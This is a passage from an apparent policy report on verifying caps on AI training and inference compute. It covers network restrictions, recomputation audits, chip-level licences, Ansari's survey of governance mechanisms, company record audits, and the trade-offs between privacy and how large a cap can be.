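All three classifiers are meant to detect training, but much of the computation in reinforcement learning is physically inference. The chips that generate a model's attempts do the same work as chips that generate responses for customers, so a perfect classifier would label both as inference. None of the three studies lists reinforcement learning among its ordinary training workloads.

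Network traffic is a better sign of training. In reinforcement learning, the model's attempts go to a trainer, which sends back updated parameters. For a model with 100 billion parameters, each full update is 200 gigabytes, far more than ordinary customers' text. Network sensors could detect such transfers without reading the text.

An inspector could also restrict a group of chips' connection to the outside while letting chips within the group, for example 128 of them, communicate quickly. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods and think it needs only minor changes to existing technology. At the speed MIRI assumes, sixteen H100s could generate about 79,000 tokens a second, which takes roughly 2.5 megabits per second to send. A link of 10 megabits per second would carry this easily but would take 44 hours to send one 200-gigabyte update.

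Training methods that exchange less data would weaken the restriction. Reinforcement learning already needs fewer exchanges than pretraining, according to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling*. The restriction also allows inference by design, so it supports a cap on training but does not limit inference.

### Recomputing a sample

Inspectors could learn more from the operator's own records if they had a way to check them. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe a method that combines declared workloads with physical measurements. In outline, it works like this:

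1. The operator records the code, model, inputs, outputs and chip time for every job.
2. The inspector chooses some of the jobs at random.
3. A separate cluster that both sides trust repeats parts of these jobs and compares the results.
4. The inspector adds up the chip time that all the declared jobs should have needed and compares it with an estimate from power meters or other sensors.

Random checks of the records follow the same arithmetic as repeated sampling. If 1% of the records are false, 300 checks have a 95% chance of including at least one false record. If 0.1% are false, the same chance requires about 3,000 checks. These checks cover only jobs that appear in the records, so the comparison in step 4 has to reveal the missing ones. A 5% error in that comparison at a site with 100,000 H100s would leave 5,000 chips unexplained, and those chips could reach MIRI's training cap in 2.3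 days at the speed MIRI assumes.

Repeating an inference may not produce the same answer, because models choose tokens partly at random and small rounding differences between chips can change which token comes next. *DiFR* (2025) deals with the randomness by having the provider and the inspector use the same random numbers. It reports that the method detects even subtle changes in how a provider runs a model. The researchers have not tested it with speculative decoding, a common shortcut in which a small model drafts text for a larger one to check. In *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) estimate how much variation is legitimate and flag answers that fall outside it, to stop an attacker from smuggling a model's parameters out inside ordinary answers. Their tests on models with 3 to 30 billion parameters suggest that the method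 would add little to providers' costs.

A successful match shows that the declared model produced this answer from this prompt, but not why someone requested it. An attempt generated for reinforcement learning, a customer's homework and one step of a cyberattack would all pass this check. To tell them apart, an inspector has to know who sent the request and where the answer went.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design that combines recomputation with devices that copy network traffic, and that doesn't require the two sides to trust each other's digital chips. No such system is in use. In August 2026, the think tank IFP was still recommending that the US government arrange for someone to build a single fully verifiable data centre.

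### Measuring one system's output

To limit individual systems, Keep the Future Human proposes building controls into the chips. A chip with a *metered licence* does a set amount of work, then stops until an authority renews its permission. The *allow-list* of permitted connections mentioned earlier would also limit speed, since a group of 100 H100s could reach only about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A *signed compute record* states what the chip ran and how much computation it used, and is signed with a secret key stored in the hardware so that others can check it.

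The next table compares these controls with the tools AI services already use. The waiting times are estimates by Ansari, MIRI, and Scher and Thiergart.

| Tool | What it does | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Token metering | Counts the tokens each account uses | In commercial use |
| Rate limits | Cap how fast each account can use a model | In commercial use |
| Secure enclave | Shows which model ran, without exposing the data | Exists in some chips; two to three years from general use in model services |
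| Metered licence, allow-list or speed limit in the chip | Restricts how much, with whom or how fast a chip computes | Proposed; two to five years for versions that resist a capable owner |
| Signed record for each output | Ties an answer to its prompt, model and hardware | Research; five to ten years |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Proves that a model gave an answer, without revealing the model or the prompt | Works for small models; five to ten years |

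Aguirre is more optimistic about the chip controls because, he writes, the relevant chips already contain the hardware needed for a first version. MIRI takes its estimate of two to five years from a 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues, and by late 2025 it knew of no significant progress since. Both may be right, because today's security features mostly protect a chip's owner from outsiders, while a treaty needs chips that stay secure when the owner is a government trying to break them. An owner who extracted a chip's secret key could sign false records.

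Even secure chips would count only their own computation, not all the computation behind an answer. Aguirre's definition of that total includes computation by any other AI system whose text influenced the answer. Ordinary text carries no signed record of the computation that produced it, so that computation can no longer be traced once someone copies a paragraph from one program to another. A signed record can prove that a system used at least a certain amount of computation, but not that it used no more.

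Ordinary account controls can do more today. Ansari reports that Anthropic's published limits range from 30,000 input tokens per minute for new customers to 10 million for the largest. Processing 10 million tokens a minute with a model of 100 billion active parameters takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The company could therefore enforce a cap of 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per customer by lowering the limits already in its software. This would restrict honest companies and their customers, but not an operator who runs the model privately.

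### Ansari's survey of mechanisms

Ansari rated 20 ways to govern inference, from token counts to a switch that suspends a model. Fifteen have a commercial foundation, meaning that at least one major provider already uses the underlying technology. This is a low bar, since published test results meet it even though outsiders have to trust the developer to report them accurately.

Ansari also rated each mechanism against developers, operators, users and people who modify a model, at three levels of skill and resources. Thirteen of the 20 are adequate against an unsophisticated user. Seventeen are inadequate against an operator with the resources of a state, and the other three offer partial protection: secure enclaves, signatures on a model's use of tools, and rate limits.

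The ratings are largely one person's judgement. A second rater scored the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without. The second rater did not score how well the mechanisms would withstand an adversary.

The finding about states hardly depends on the exact scores, though. Most of the mechanisms operate inside a commercial service, which a government with its own chips and a copy of the model doesn't need. Even the partial rating for rate limits seems generous. Ansari justifies it by arguing that a state would still need a commercial platform to operate at commercial scale, but a government secretly searching for software flaws has no customers to reach.

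Ansari rated verification mechanisms mostly as companies offer them today, without on-site treaty inspections. Physical inspection, power meters and recomputation could make some of them much stronger. Verifying that a state is complying with an inference limit would therefore depend on the same site access that a training cap needs, and inspectors would have more to check.

### Auditing a company's records

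Dean and Larsen have the most detailed plan for companies that agree to be audited. Their log would record the user, chip type, time and amount of chip time for each request to a model, and whether the conversation was later used in training. The last entry matters because attempts generated for reinforcement learning look like ordinary use. The company would log such attempts as internal inference for capabilities research. AI would do some of the classifying and people would do the rest.

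The company would publish totals for the auditor to check, along with descriptions of about 30 projects that it had classed as something other than capabilities research. These projects would be chosen at random, in proportion to the compute they used. If 10% of the compute classed this way were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance of including at least one mislabelled project. If 2% were mislabelled, the chance would be 45%. Someone would still have to recognise from the description that the project was mislabelled.

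Dean and Larsen don't think the basic version could hold up in a real slowdown, when companies would have strong reasons to cheat. They estimate that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even under significant adversarial pressure. This figure is a forecast, not a result from a trial audit. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% of its compute for capabilities research might really be using 21%, which is 40% more than a 15% limit would allow.

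That may be good enough to slow AI research, which the limit would still cut to about a third of its present share in their example. But it is far too loose to catch a single dangerous task. A company with the equivalent of a million H100s could use 6% of them, or 60,000 chips, to finish the 2 × 10²¹ FLOP job in about half a minute at peak speed.

Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly every plan for restricting the inputs to AI research, short of switching off the chips, needs audits like these, because otherwise a company can do the forbidden work on unmonitored computers. The same applies to a limit on inference, except that a violator might need far fewer computers.

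People inside a company may notice violations that its records don't show. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence as three of their six layers of verification, and consider these three the most ready to use. They work best when a violation involves many people, so they are better suited to detecting a large secret training run, which needs a sizeable team, than a long inference job, which one employee could start.

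### Privacy, secrecy and the size of the target

Inspectors would learn the least about inference from the checks that best protect customers' privacy. A power reading contains none of a customer's text, but it can't show whether 1,000 requests belong to one task. To find that out, an inspector needs account records and perhaps the conversations themselves. Ansari compares this to surveillance of communications rather than financial reporting, and notes that it is unclear how much privacy law would permit. Some customers also pay for services that store none of their text, and by default OpenAI keeps its abuse-detection logs for only 30 days. An inspector could not reconstruct a six-month task unless providers kept much more data.

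Companies, too, have secrets that verification could expose. To repeat an answer, the trusted cluster needs the model's parameters, which may be the company's most valuable property. Even a sensor on a power cable can leak information. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered a model's design or parameters from physical signals. Secure enclaves would reduce the risk once they were good enough. Baker and colleagues also warn that verification could concentrate power, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the same devices.

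Aguirre replies that only large clusters and a few companies need watching. Inspectors would collect measurements from the hardware without needing access to data or models. Baker and colleagues likewise limit their plan to work that uses thousands of chips for several months. This answers most of the privacy objection, and Mueller's point as well, because a regulator could leave small and private computers alone.

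The remaining protection depends on how high the cap is. The next table lists caps for a single system and how hard MIRI thinks it would be to find a site that could reach each one.

| Cap, FLOP/s | H100s at peak speed | Finding a site that size |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰ | 100,000 | Easy |
| 10¹⁹ | 10,000 | Probably fairly easy |
| 10¹⁸ | 1,000 | Unclear |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | Possibly quite difficult below this size |
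| 10¹⁶ | 10 | Difficult; even 16 chips would be a challenge |

Aguirre's cap of 10²⁰ FLOP/s is therefore the easiest to verify. A site with fewer than 100,000 H100s can't exceed it alone, so inspectors could concentrate on the few larger sites and on groups of sites that might be working together. They would still have to judge whether a large data centre was running one system or many, but they could do so by checking the operator's records and staying on site permanently.

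A cap low enough to delay someone with a single dangerous task would apply to clusters that are probably too small for inspectors to find. Commercial providers could impose the cap on their customers through the quotas they already use, but this wouldn't cover anyone running a downloaded model on a few chips.
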